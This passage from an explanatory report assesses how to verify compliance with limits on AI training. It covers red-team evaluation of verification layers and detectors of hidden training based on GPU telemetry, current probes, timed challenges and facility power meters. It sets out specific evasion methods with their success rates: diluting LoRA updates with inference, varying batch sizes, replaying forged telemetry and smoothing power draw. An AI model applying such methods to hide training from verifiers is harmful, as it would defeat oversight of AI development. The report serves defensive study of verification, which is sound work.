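| Qwen3-4B (language) | 86% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| BERT-large (text classification) | 100% | 2% | 11% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of targets on which the attack produced the wrong answer. OVIG's result was 0% at every interval tested, up to 2,000 steps.

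This 0% does not mean a detection probability of 100%, because the company in this test picks λ so that it always passes the check. The attack fails because the changes that fit within the tolerance are too small to be useful. On the language model, the typical push was about one 70,000th of the size needed to change the answer. The attack ran for only 100 steps, and a real company might have a million. Even if the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, it would reach only about a seventh of the required size, though nobody has tested whether it grows that way.

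The margin is impressive for this attack, but the search varied only the size of a push whose direction was already fixed. An evader could look for directions with looser tolerance, or tamper with the optimizer's stored state, which Su and colleagues leave out of scope. The scheme's designers ran the test themselves, as did the designers of most of the 13 defenses that were later broken.

The committee also has to recheck the right stretch. In one recommended setup, it rechecks 25 of 500 stretches. If a company cheats in only one, there is a 95% chance that the committee never rechecks that stretch, in which case the company doesn't need to stay within the tolerance. If it cheats in ten, the chance that the committee rechecks at least one of them rises to about 40%. Su and colleagues rely on a deposit, about $490 in their example, to make cheating unprofitable. A deposit may deter a company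 that wants to save on computing costs, but a state has other reasons to cheat.

### When an attack fails

An attack can fail because the layer is strong or because the attack is weak. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) states that a failed attack counts as evidence that the layer is strong only if the attack is more likely to succeed against a weak system than against a sound one. An attack that fails against every system does not meet this condition. A tester can check whether an attack meets it in four ways before reporting a high detection probability.

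An attack's failure against a protected classifier shows nothing about the defense if the attack also fails against an unprotected one. Su and colleagues ruled out this problem, since their attack succeeded on 86% to 100% of targets when nothing constrained it.

If a verification layer has no check at all, any violation passes, so the tester needs a deliberately weak check for comparison. Jia and colleagues had one in the random check, which their joined records would almost always have passed.

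An attack's success rate should never fall when the attacker may change the input more, try longer or learn more about the defense. The white-box attack on thermometer encoding broke this rule.

Another of the 13 defenses, a complicated classifier with three networks and several random steps, showed a similar warning sign. Its designers let the attacker change each pixel of a handwritten digit by half the full brightness range. Such an attacker can turn every digit into the same gray square, so accuracy should have collapsed. The designers' attacks failed to reduce it to zero, and Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the attacks were inadequate.

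The tester should also increase the number of steps until the attack's success rate stops rising, and repeat the search from different starting points. Tramèr and colleagues say that repeating the search can often, by itself, lower a defense's accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

Su and colleagues' attack on the language model succeeded on 86% of targets with no check, but on 100% when it had to pass a distance check every 2,000 steps. A constraint should not help an attacker, so a tester who saw this pattern would need to explain it before trusting either number. The two runs may differ in some other way, such as how long the attack had to take effect.

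If random search does better than a guided attack, the guided attack has a fault. After the standard attacks had failed on the classifier with three networks, Tramèr and colleagues tried random changes. A few thousand tries reduced its accuracy on handwritten digits to below 50%.

The random search also revealed an unexpected weakness. The classifier's random steps made it mislabel 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any one try, so an attacker could submit the same image until it made a mistake. The designers could fix this by averaging over more random draws, though this would slow classification. A verifier whose layer has a similar random element should find out whether an evader gets repeated tries and whether failed tries have consequences.

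The tester can check whether the attack was strong enough by giving the attackers a copy of the layer with a weakness planted in it, without telling them what it is. For example, the copy's power-meter detector might ignore a few minutes of every hour. If the attackers miss the planted weakness, they could have missed real ones too. Planting several weaknesses of different kinds gives a better idea of what the attackers tend to overlook.

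A fake defense can serve the same purpose. One of the 13 defenses contained a final calculation that left the classifier's answers unchanged in theory but made its gradient unreliable. Removing that calculation was enough to break the defense. A tester could add a similar one to an unprotected classifier and see whether the attackers report the classifier as robust.

An attack that passes all four checks may still be far from the best available, because the checks can reveal a faulty search but not a strategy that nobody thought of. Planting weaknesses has a similar limit, since testers can only plant those they can imagine.

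### Who should do the attacking

Designers know their layer best and can test it with little effort while they can still change it. Jia and colleagues, for example, themselves pointed out that an evader could crowd out the check with large genuine steps. But designers also benefit when an attack fails, so they may stop attacking too early. The record of the 13 defenses suggests that designers' own tests are not enough to support a published detection probability.

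Independent teams have the opposite incentive, because they gain from announcing a break. Zhang and colleagues found a real weakness within months but described it as more general than it was, and the designers corrected them. A verifier can use this rivalry by having each side check the other's work. Tramèr and colleagues made that possible by offering the designers the code for all their attacks before publishing it.

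An open competition brings in people with different habits and ideas. In the 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, the human competitors together succeeded more often than the automated search, so the search alone would have made the defenses look stronger than they were. Because the human result combines the efforts of many people, it doesn't show that a typical competitor was better than the search.

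A competition carries a risk for verifiers that most researchers don't face. Competitors need something to attack, and if the verifier gives them a copy of the layer, it could also reach an evader, who could then rehearse on it. The verifier might limit entry to vetted teams, or share the design but withhold the thresholds and random choices that it can change later.

Automated attackers have improved since Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated." In the search that Nasr and colleagues ran, a language model revised its own attempts. This automated much of the fourth stage, in which the attacker studies a failure and tries again, but people still chose the overall approach and adapted it to each defense.

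An AI agent that can read code could also help with the earlier stages by listing what a layer relies on and proposing objectives. It could try many more ideas than a small team can, at least where a trial needs only software. Trials take longer when a layer depends on physical equipment, so the tester can let the agent search in a simulation and then try the best strategies it finds on the equipment, as an evader might.

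It is unclear how well automated search can find rare failures, and Kaur calls this the most important open question for her analysis. Until someone measures this, a failed automated search is weaker evidence that a layer works than a failed attempt by people and AI agents working together, with full knowledge of the design and a reward for breaking it.

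## Detecting hidden AI training from chip telemetry and supply current

A chip training a model draws power, heats up and moves data in different patterns from one running inference. A verifier who measures these effects can look for hidden training without reading the operator's code or data. In 2026, two teams built detectors on this idea and then tried to evade them. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own telemetry. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp used a probe on a chip's power cable.

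### How training and inference differ physically

Training and inference both run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Inference uses a forward pass, in which an input goes through the model once to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each of the model's internal numbers contributed to its error, and an optimizer update, which adjusts those numbers. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much as running inference on it.

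The optimizer update is the most distinctive step in training, because inference has no equivalent. Its speed depends on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, and the current drops briefly during the update. When training runs on several GPUs, they also exchange results regularly, which creates recognizable bursts of traffic.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that an evader can shift the extra energy use but not avoid it. That holds for a fixed amount of text, but a verifier reading a power gauge doesn't know how much text the chip has processed. An operator who trains at a third of the pace may use no more energy per hour than one who runs inference at full speed.

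The energy needed for each calculation also varies. On an A100 GPU, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation. Most of this 25-fold range came from the number format, which sets how precisely the chip stores each number. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a further factor of nearly two. The lowest figure came from multiplying zeros, so useful work would not span the whole range. Still, the operator controls both the number format and the values, and a power meter doesn't show which ones are in use.

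Another simple test would measure how much calculation a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. Rahman and Tajdari measured this ratio for 286 configurations of inference and similar work on an H100 GPU, and 35% fell within the range typical of training. Detectors therefore also track how the readings change over time. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* does this with power readings from a single GPU.

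### Nine readings on nine GPU models

Nvidia's GPUs measure their own condition, and software can collect these measurements without slowing the machine down. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine measurements once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic into and out of the GPU.

They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to data-center hardware. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that they had disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The detector divides the readings into short windows and computes 166 statistics for each. A random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, then decides whether the window contains training. For 30-second windows, the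 results were:

| Measure | Share of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all windows, labeled correctly | 98.2% |
| Detection probability | windows with training, flagged | 98.9% |
| False-alarm rate | windows without training, flagged | 3.1% |

Accuracy depends on the share of test windows that contain training. If one window in 100 contained training, the same detector would be 97.0% accurate. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate, even though it would detect no training.

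At a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, a GPU doing only legitimate work would set off about 88 false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to combine results from many windows before accusing anyone.

Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as results for undisguised workloads, but the figures come from 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised, so the test must have included disguised training. Each test used runs that the detector had not trained on, but the detector could have trained on other runs of the same workload. The 98.2% is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect training under a disguise that was absent from its training data.

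### Five rounds of evasion and retraining

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds of testing. In each round, they designed new evasion strategies aimed at the current detector's weaknesses, then hardened the detector against them. They tried 20 families of strategies in total, each a group of variants on one idea.

In the first four rounds, the evasion strategies changed how hard the GPU worked, reduced memory use, imitated other kinds of work, mixed training with inference, or spread training over several GPUs. In the fifth round, the evader had white-box access to the detector. One strategy exploited how the detector divides time into windows. In another, the evader consulted a copy of the detector during training.

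The table gives the share of disguised training that each detector caught. The ranges cover the different strategies in a round.

| Round | Type of evasion | Previous detector | Hardened detector, strategy seen | Hardened detector, strategy held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU is | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
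| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods, one GPU | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading training over several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | White-box attacks | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

Every run behind these figures contained training, so accuracy here equals detection probability. The results by round do not include false-alarm rates, so it is unclear whether hardening made the detector more likely to flag honest inference.

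Hardening the detector against one kind of evasion did not always help against the next. In round 3, the detector from round 2 caught 48–57% of the new strategies, while the original detector, trained without disguised examples, caught 52–60%. The previous detector did better in round 4, catching at least 71% of everything. But once the evader could inspect the detector, the lowest detection rate fell back to 6%, the same as in round 1.

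### Who moves last

The last three columns of the table measure different things, and the right one for a verifier depends on which side, the verifier or the adversary, can adapt to the other.

If the evader moves last, the verifier has already installed a detector, and the evader has studied it and chosen a disguise to beat it. The relevant detection rate is therefore that of the previous detector, which ranged from 6% to 100% across the white-box strategies. An evader who knew which strategy was best would be caught 6% of the time.

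If the verifier moves last, the detection probability is 100%. This assumes that the evader keeps using the same strategy after the verifier has trained on it, and that the verifier has recordings of the strategy that it knows contain training. Rahman and Tajdari had labeled recordings because they made them themselves. A real verifier who misses a hidden training run has no reason to label the readings as training, so it would have to learn of the strategy from its own testers, a whistleblower or some other layer.

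The held-out figures come from tests in which the verifier had hardened the detector against other strategies but not the one tested, and the evader had not seen the hardened detector. Average detection was 43% for one of the two white-box families and 87% for the other. These families had three and eight variants, so at least one variant was caught no more than 43% of the time.

Even 43% may be too high for a truly new strategy. After seeing the white-box attacks, Rahman and Tajdari added new statistics to the detector, some inspired by an evader who claimed memory before needing it. They excluded recordings of the held-out strategy from the training data, but they already knew about the strategy when they chose what the detector should look at.

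The evader did not get a sixth round to study the hardened detector, so the held-out figure is only an upper bound on what the verifier could expect against an evader who had studied it. Rahman and Tajdari call for more white-box rounds to find out whether detectors gradually get harder to beat or whether an evader with full access can always beat them.

The researchers describe round 5 as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its detector. But they released their detector and invited others to attack it, so anyone who relies on that version should assume that evaders have a copy. A regulator could train a private version on other data, but an evader could then train a substitute for it, as attackers did with image detectors.

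Under an agreement, the verifier has to install a detector before the evader decides how to cheat, so the evader would normally move last while that detector is in use. Updating the detector frequently would shorten the time a successful disguise keeps working. The verifier could also store the readings and run later detectors on them. The evader would then need a disguise that works even against detectors that don't exist yet, although an alarm might come only after the training had finished.

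### Which held-out strategies were hardest to catch

The hardened detector's detection rate on held-out strategies averaged 95.2% without the white-box attacks and 92.2% with them. Gargiulo and Kulp quote the 92.2% figure. The 98.2% accuracy that Rahman and Tajdari report is for the whole collection of runs, with no strategy held out. It is easy to confuse with the held-out averages, especially because they mention it in the same sentence as their held-out tests.

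The rates behind these averages vary widely. Five of the 20 families had a detection rate below 90%:

| Family | Detection when held out |
|---|---|
| White-box, training only a small add-on to the model | 42.6% |
| Keeping the GPU lightly loaded | 59.1% |
| Controlling the load automatically | 80.4% |
| Mixing training into inference | 87.3% |
| White-box, training the whole model | 87.4% |

The family that was hardest to detect used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adapt a finished model by training a small set of extra numbers and leaving the original model unchanged. Its optimizer updates are therefore short, and the evader made them even harder to detect by surrounding them with real inference.

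How much this weakness matters depends on what the evader wants to do. LoRA can adapt an existing model to a new task, but it is not a way to train a large new one from scratch. An evader using this strategy may therefore be unable to violate an agreement that restricts only very large training runs. If the agreement also restricts changes to existing models, the 42.6% figure applies directly.

The results from several GPUs are more relevant to large runs. Detection in the held-out tests was between 99.6% and 100%, apparently because the traffic between GPUs gave the detector more information. These results are weakened because none of the four multi-GPU families was a white-box attack, and each was closely related to strategies that the detector trained on.

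The tests also used at most eight GPUs each, all in one machine. At its advertised top speed for a common number format, one A100 would take about 10,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so a run of that size needs thousands of GPUs in many machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect such runs to remain distinctive because they require so much communication, but they have not tested this.

The tests also limited evaders to PyTorch, a standard programming toolkit for AI. An evader who rewrote the low-level programs that run on the GPU could control its behavior more finely. The tests also left out some honest workloads, such as inference services with many simultaneous users, whose irregular demand might set off more false alarms.

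### Readings that an operator could forge

All of these results assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari consider two evaders: a cloud customer who rents GPUs and an operator who owns the machines. The customer controls only their own programs, so the cloud company can trust the GPU's readings. The operator controls all the software on the machines and could send the verifier invented numbers.

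Suppose an operator recorded the readings from an honest inference job and replayed them to the verifier during training. The detector would receive only inference readings, so its detection probability would fall to its false-alarm rate, however much it had been hardened.

To prevent forged telemetry, Rahman and Tajdari say the GPU would need a way to take readings that the operator cannot tamper with, a signature on each message to show that it is genuine and recent, and a check that nobody has altered the monitoring program. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the tamper-resistant hardware and software needed for this do not exist yet. When the operator owns the chips, the detection rates therefore show what telemetry could achieve if forgery were prevented.

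One small experiment suggests that an outside measurement can reveal power use that the GPU's own readings miss, even when those readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer plugged into a power-measuring socket. For ordinary work, each extra watt that the GPU reported corresponded to about one extra watt at the wall. But four of the evasion families kept the computer's main processor busy, and the machine then drew 180 to 230 watts more than the GPU reported, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work.

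### A current probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200, a data-center GPU, and recorded the current ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. Unless someone tampers with the probe, an operator who controls the GPU can change the readings only by changing the computation itself. A power meter on a whole facility, which Kimpson and colleagues studied, has the same advantage.

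The probe measures only changes in the current, so its readings cannot be added up to give the energy used. Instead, the detector has to recognize training from the pattern of rises and falls. Nearly all the useful information was in fluctuations slower than 20,000 per second. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 measurements, accuracy fell by about two percentage points. A verifier could therefore use a much slower recorder and collect far less data.

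The 930 honest recordings covered 17 families of language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. The detector sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested on model families it had not trained on. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The 97% is not directly comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2%, because theirs is for two categories instead of three.

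Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They split the optimizer update into pieces, slowed the work down, mixed ordinary training with inference, or mixed LoRA training with inference. They tested three versions of the detector:

| Strategy | Trained on honest recordings only | Hardened, strategy held out | Hardened, models held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
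| Slowing the work | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixing in inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

These ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over the 17 model families. Rahman and Tajdari's 43–87% is the spread between two strategies, so it is not comparable to the probe's 48–88% for the hardest strategy, although the two ranges look almost identical. Their most comparable result is the 42.6% for their LoRA family.

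Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the faster probe makes such evasion substantially harder. The comparison only weakly supports this, because Rahman and Tajdari's evaders had studied the detector's internals, while the four disguises tested against the probe were general ways of hiding training. Gargiulo and Kulp say that their attacks are not a comprehensive test. They also point out that the probe needs only five seconds of data, but Rahman and Tajdari's detector also reached 98.15% accuracy with five-second windows, though that figure is not specific to LoRA.

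The last column shows that the detector handled new models better than new strategies. When trained on examples of the LoRA disguise from some models, it caught 86–100% of it on others. A verifier that has examples of a strategy may therefore not need them for every model.

### A rule written for one strategy

In the LoRA disguise, the optimizer update takes up only about 1% of a five-second recording, so it barely changes the detector's statistics, which cover the whole recording. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that changes a recording's label from inference to training if the current shows a short, deep drop with the frequencies typical of an update. With the strategy held out, this raised detection from 48–88% to at least 98%.

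They designed the rule after seeing the strategy, and say they introduced it to improve detection of diluted LoRA. They set its threshold using only honest recordings, but they chose to look for a brief drop because they knew this strategy left one. The 98% is therefore a result for a verifier that responds to a strategy it has already seen, even though the forest had never trained on that strategy. The comparable figure for a strategy the verifier doesn't know is 48–88%.

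The rule may well be useful against other disguises, because it looks for a step that training needs. Gargiulo and Kulp applied it only to the LoRA recordings, and no evader has yet tried to beat it. In a fair test, an independent team would receive the rule and be free to reshape the update. If they could hide the drop only by making training much slower, the rule would be worth keeping even if it did not always work.

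The rule also causes more false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the threshold so that it added none on the honest recordings they used to set it, but on other honest recordings it raised the hardened detector's false-alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points. If honest work in the field resembled those recordings, a verifier who checked every five-second period would get about 430 more false alarms per GPU each day.

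Real customer traffic may not closely resemble the inference recordings, in which the models only read text. A working chatbot also generates its answer piece by piece, which uses the GPU differently. Gargiulo and Kulp matched inference to training as closely as they could, which makes the two harder to tell apart, but the recordings do not show how often real customer traffic would set off the alarm.

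### What the disguises cost

Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much each disguise slowed training on four models. The evader processed 28% to 69% less text per second than in honest training of the whole model, so a run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

The slowdown from the LoRA disguise varied most between models. It slowed training by 69% on the smallest model but by only 34% on the largest, which activates just part of its network at a time. There were too few models to tell whether size or design made the difference. These figures also don't measure model quality. LoRA changes only a small part of the model, so an evader who needs to train all of it might not get an equally good model from the same amount of text.

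A state with enough GPUs and time could accept even the longest of these delays. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that evasion would be uneconomic for the largest models, but they leave the cost of white-box evasion to future work, and the probe study covers only models of up to 21 billion parameters on one GPU.

Reliance on that single GPU is also the main limitation of the probe's detection rates. Rahman and Tajdari's detectors were at least 90% accurate across data-center chips, even when trained on only one chip model. The probe may carry over equally well, but testing this requires recordings from more GPUs. Both sensors respond to the same computation, so one disguise might defeat both.

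### Timed challenges for untrusted machines

A verifier that has no probe and cannot trust the GPU's readings could still give the GPU work and time its response. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways to do this, assuming that the operator may have altered both the computer and the GPU.

Three of them are puzzles that the verifier sends over a network. One requires many guesses, another requires a long chain of steps that the GPU cannot do in parallel, and the third requires large multiplications of the kind that AI models use. A GPU that is busy with something else takes longer to answer. When the researchers ran language models on the same GPU, the answers arrived later, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

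The fourth method uses the GPU's memory. The verifier fills much of it with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks a question that the GPU can answer quickly only if the data is still there. Monfared and colleagues placed 60 gigabytes in the memory of an H100. When the data was in the computer's ordinary memory instead, the answer took over a third of a second longer. Running a model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the data out of the GPU, which caused a detectable delay.

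These methods detect that a GPU is busy or that its memory is full, but they do not distinguish training from inference. The language models in the experiments were running inference. The methods would suit a rule that certain GPUs must stay idle, or that operators may use only part of the memory, better than a rule that allows inference and restricts training. They also interfere with legitimate work, because the puzzles compete with it for processor time and the memory test takes up space that the operator has paid for.

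Monfared and colleagues give no detection probability or false-alarm rate, because they have not yet set thresholds for when an answer is too late. Their method can identify the model of GPU but not the individual chip, so an operator could use a spare GPU of the same model to answer correctly and on time while another did the training. They accept this in their threat model, but a verifier looking for undeclared training could not.

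## Detecting hidden AI training from a facility power meter

A power meter on a facility's supply line measures the combined power draw of all the chips, so the verifier needs no access to the chips themselves, as it would with chip-level sensors. However, total energy use is a poor measure of how much computation took place. In a companion paper, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work an operator could fit into a plausible energy total. In the worst case, the verifier could not use the total to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machines could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. That bound combines extremes that may not be possible together, but one schedule they considered could still hide at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% only under the most favorable assumptions, such as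 letting the verifier re-run the declared work.

The meter is more useful for finding the rhythm of training, in which the chips calculate and exchange results in rounds that last about a second. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a detector could find this rhythm when the operator tried to hide it.

### A simulated facility

Both the facility and the meter were simulated. One large job uses 90% of the computing power, and several small training runs share the rest. The large job is inference if the operator is honest and training if the operator is cheating. The verifier owns the meter, and the operator cannot tamper with it. The operator controls everything behind the meter and knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification, but not the random noise in the readings.

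The simulated training follows a model that Ko and Zhu built to study effects on the electricity grid in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Power is high for 55% to 80% of each round, then drops by about 30% while the chips exchange results. Ko and Zhu had no public measurements from such facilities, so they assumed 0.5 to 1.5 rounds per second, based on reports of oscillations near one per second. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real power readings. The false-alarm rates depend on that model, so they are less certain than they appear in the simulation.

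### Following a wandering rhythm

A simple detector looks for one frequency that stands out over the whole recording. The better of two such tests caught 98% of undisguised training when the rhythm was steady. The same test caught only 59% when the rhythm wandered by about 0.1 rounds per second, and 23% at 0.4.

Kimpson and colleagues instead used a tracker that can follow a changing frequency. Engineers developed the method for sonar, and astronomers later used it to search for gravitational waves. It processes five minutes of readings as follows:

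1. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping pieces, each 16 seconds long.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the median for that piece.
3. Choose one frequency per piece so that together they form the strongest path through the recording. Each change of frequency between neighboring pieces carries a penalty, which grows with the size of the change.
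4. Raise an alarm if the path's score is above the threshold.

The score is:

score = (total strength along the path − total penalty) ÷ number of pieces

The Viterbi algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths without trying them all. If the rhythm drifts slowly, the path can follow it with little penalty. Inference also produces a best path, but it only links chance fluctuations. In one example, that path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

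The tracker detected every undisguised run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 rounds per second, and 96% of them at 1.5, the largest drift tested. The false-alarm rate was 1% per five-minute window.

These results require a meter that takes at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second reduced it to 32%, because this cancels out a rise and fall that takes one second. A verifier using an ordinary slow meter could therefore miss most training even if the operator did not try to hide it.

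### Eight ways to hide

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight strategies at 46 settings in total. The table gives the largest share of windows that each strategy hid from the tracker.

| Strategy | What the operator does | Windows hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular pauses | Adds random idle time between rounds | 24% |
| Drift | Lets the pace wander | 3% |
| Varying the work | Changes how much the chips calculate in each round | 55% |
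| Slipping | Shifts the start of each round at random | 0% |
| Relocation | Moves the pace toward the edge of the searched range | 0% |
| Softening | Makes power rise and fall gradually | 0% |
| Filling | Raises power while the chips communicate | 0% |
| Dilution | Gives more of the facility's power to other training jobs | 0% |

Each result comes from 200 windows, so a true rate of 1% or 2% could still appear as 0%.

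The fixed-frequency tests did much worse. Seven of the eight strategies hid a large share of windows from them. Irregular pauses hid 88% of windows but made training take 159% longer. Varying the work also hid 88%, and it did not slow the chips. A verifier who had tested only undisguised training with a steady rhythm would have reported a 98% detection rate for a test that an informed operator could evade most of the time without any slowdown.

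The operator varies how many small batches of text the chips process before each update to the model. Honest training in the simulation used eight batches per update. Large changes from one round to the next leave no slowly moving frequency for the tracker to follow.

In the version that produced the 55% figure, about one round in nine had 64 or more batches, which raised the average to 25 per round. Kimpson and colleagues then tried a balanced version that kept the average at eight, with about two-thirds of rounds having between 2 and 13 batches. This version hid 73% of windows, leaving a detection probability of 27%, and cost the operator less.

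The second attempt's much better result suggests that further searching could find an even better disguise. The detector's designers also devised all the disguises, and they describe their search as limited. The 27% figure is therefore an upper bound on the tracker's worst-case detection probability per window.

The verifier can improve the tracker too. When Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best one, detection of the balanced version rose from 28% to 36% on a fresh set of windows. This change needs no new equipment, but most of the training still went undetected.

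### What the disguise costs

When the operator varies the work, the model learns less from the same amount of text. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on a small, 30-million-parameter language model. After training on 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) with the balanced disguise, the model was only as good as one trained honestly on about 207 million. The operator therefore needed 93% more computation to get an equally good model. Tuning the training settings separately for the honest and disguised runs reduced the extra computation to 81%. The version with the very long rounds, which was not tuned, needed 267% more computation.

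Part of this cost comes from the diminishing returns of large batches. According to a standard approximation that Kimpson and colleagues use:

progress from one update ∝ *B* ÷ (*B* + *N*)

Here *B* is the number of small batches in the update, and *N* measures how much the batches differ in the direction they push the model. The measured value of *N* is about 14, so going from 8 to 64 batches gives only about 2.3 times the progress for eight times the work.

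For the version with long rounds, the formula predicts an overhead of 163%, compared with the measured 267%. For the balanced version, it predicts about 25%, compared with the measured 93%. The formula assumes the best learning rate (how far each update moves the model) for every batch size, which the disguised runs did not have. One attempt to adjust the rate to each batch raised the overhead to 116%. The gap may mean that a better training method could greatly reduce the disguise's overhead, or that the formula doesn't fit this kind of training. Nobody has measured the overhead on a large model.

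### From five minutes to a day

Large training runs last for days or months, so an operator has to escape detection in a long series of windows. A day has 288. If each had an independent 27% chance of raising an alarm, then:

chance of no alarm all day = 0.73^288 ≈ 4 in 10^40

This overstates the verifier's position, because an honest facility would also set off nearly three alarms a day. The verifier could instead require at least ten alarms in a day, which would happen on fewer than one honest day in 1,000. A training run with an independent 27% chance of setting off an alarm in each window would set off about 78 a day, so it would still have practically no chance of escaping detection.

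In the simulation, 13% of such runs escaped detection. The windows of one run are not independent, because the run keeps the same basic rhythm and background jobs all day. If these make one window hard to detect, the next is probably hard to detect too. For example, if a quarter of runs were caught in every window and the rest in only 3% of windows, the average detection rate per window would still be about 27%. More windows would add little evidence about the first group, and runs in the second group would set off only about nine alarms a day.

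The actual detection rates had a similarly wide spread. When the basic rhythm was between about 0.9 and 1.3 rounds per second, the tracker detected the balanced version in 1% to 7% of windows. In 15 of the 200 simulated runs, it flagged 2% of windows or fewer, which is hard to distinguish from the 1% it flags at an honest facility.

Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows with a test that works like a series of bets. It compares each window's score with those of 5,000 honest windows, and *p* is roughly the share that scored at least as high. The verifier starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each window:

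multiplier = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*)

A window that scores higher than all the honest ones multiplies the stake by about 35, while one that scores lower than all of them halves it. The verifier raises an alarm if the stake reaches 1,000, and two top-scoring windows in a row would be enough to trigger it. At an honest facility, the multiplier averages about 1, so the stake has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000.

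The limit on false alarms holds however long the verifier watches, if honest windows are independent and resemble the 5,000 used for comparison. The verifier raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days. A real facility with a persistent background rhythm could produce more.

With this test, the tracker caught 44% of the balanced runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It caught every run with the long rounds within six hours, even though that version hid more than half its windows.

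| What the verifier observes | False-alarm rate | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training, one window | 1% per window | 96–100% |
| Balanced disguise, one window | 1% per window | 27% |
| Balanced disguise, one day | 0.1% per run | 87% |

The daily figure is higher than the window figure even though its false-alarm limit is ten times stricter and covers the whole run.

For 25 of the runs that escaped, the stake did not grow on average, so this test would probably never catch them, even with longer monitoring. Counting alarms over a month might reveal a run caught in 2% of windows, since it would set off about 170 alarms compared with 86 at an honest facility. But the verifier would need to know the false-alarm rate very accurately, because an honest facility with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would set off about as many alarms as that run.

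### The average inside the worst case

The 87% for the study's most successful disguise is an average over 200 runs with different rhythms, not the worst case. Some rhythms are much harder to detect than others, and an operator can choose to vary the work around one of the hard ones, such as 1.1 rounds per second.

Kimpson and colleagues did not test an operator who chose the rhythm to avoid detection, but the effect can be roughly inferred from their published data. If the simulated rhythms were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 rounds per second, about 80 of the 200 runs fell in the hard-to-detect range. If all 26 undetected runs were among them, the daily detection probability in that range was about 67%.

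An operator might evade detection even more reliably by also choosing the background jobs, which differed between runs and which the operator controls under the threat model. Because the operator knows the detector, they could simulate many combinations of rhythm and background and pick one that keeps the training hidden all day. If a real facility behaved like the simulated runs whose stakes never grew, the detection probability could be close to the false-alarm rate.

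This may be harder than it sounds. The rhythm depends on the model, the number of chips and the batch size, so changing it may slow training or waste computation. Kimpson and colleagues did not measure either effect. The operator's simulation may also differ from the real facility, and an operator who had to change the rhythm halfway through a run might be caught during the part that is easier to detect.

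Choosing both the rhythm and the amount of work in each round would combine two of the eight strategies, which the study tested separately. Relocation hid nothing on its own, but that is weak evidence of how well it would work combined with varying the work. A tester could measure the combined effect by fixing the rhythm at many values in turn, simulating a few hundred runs at each, and reporting the lowest daily detection probability instead of the average.

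### Power smoothing and slower rhythms

The study also left out energy storage between the chips and the meter. A battery or capacitor could charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they calculate, so that the meter reads a steady load. This would not slow training, but the operator would have to buy the equipment and would lose some energy in every cycle.

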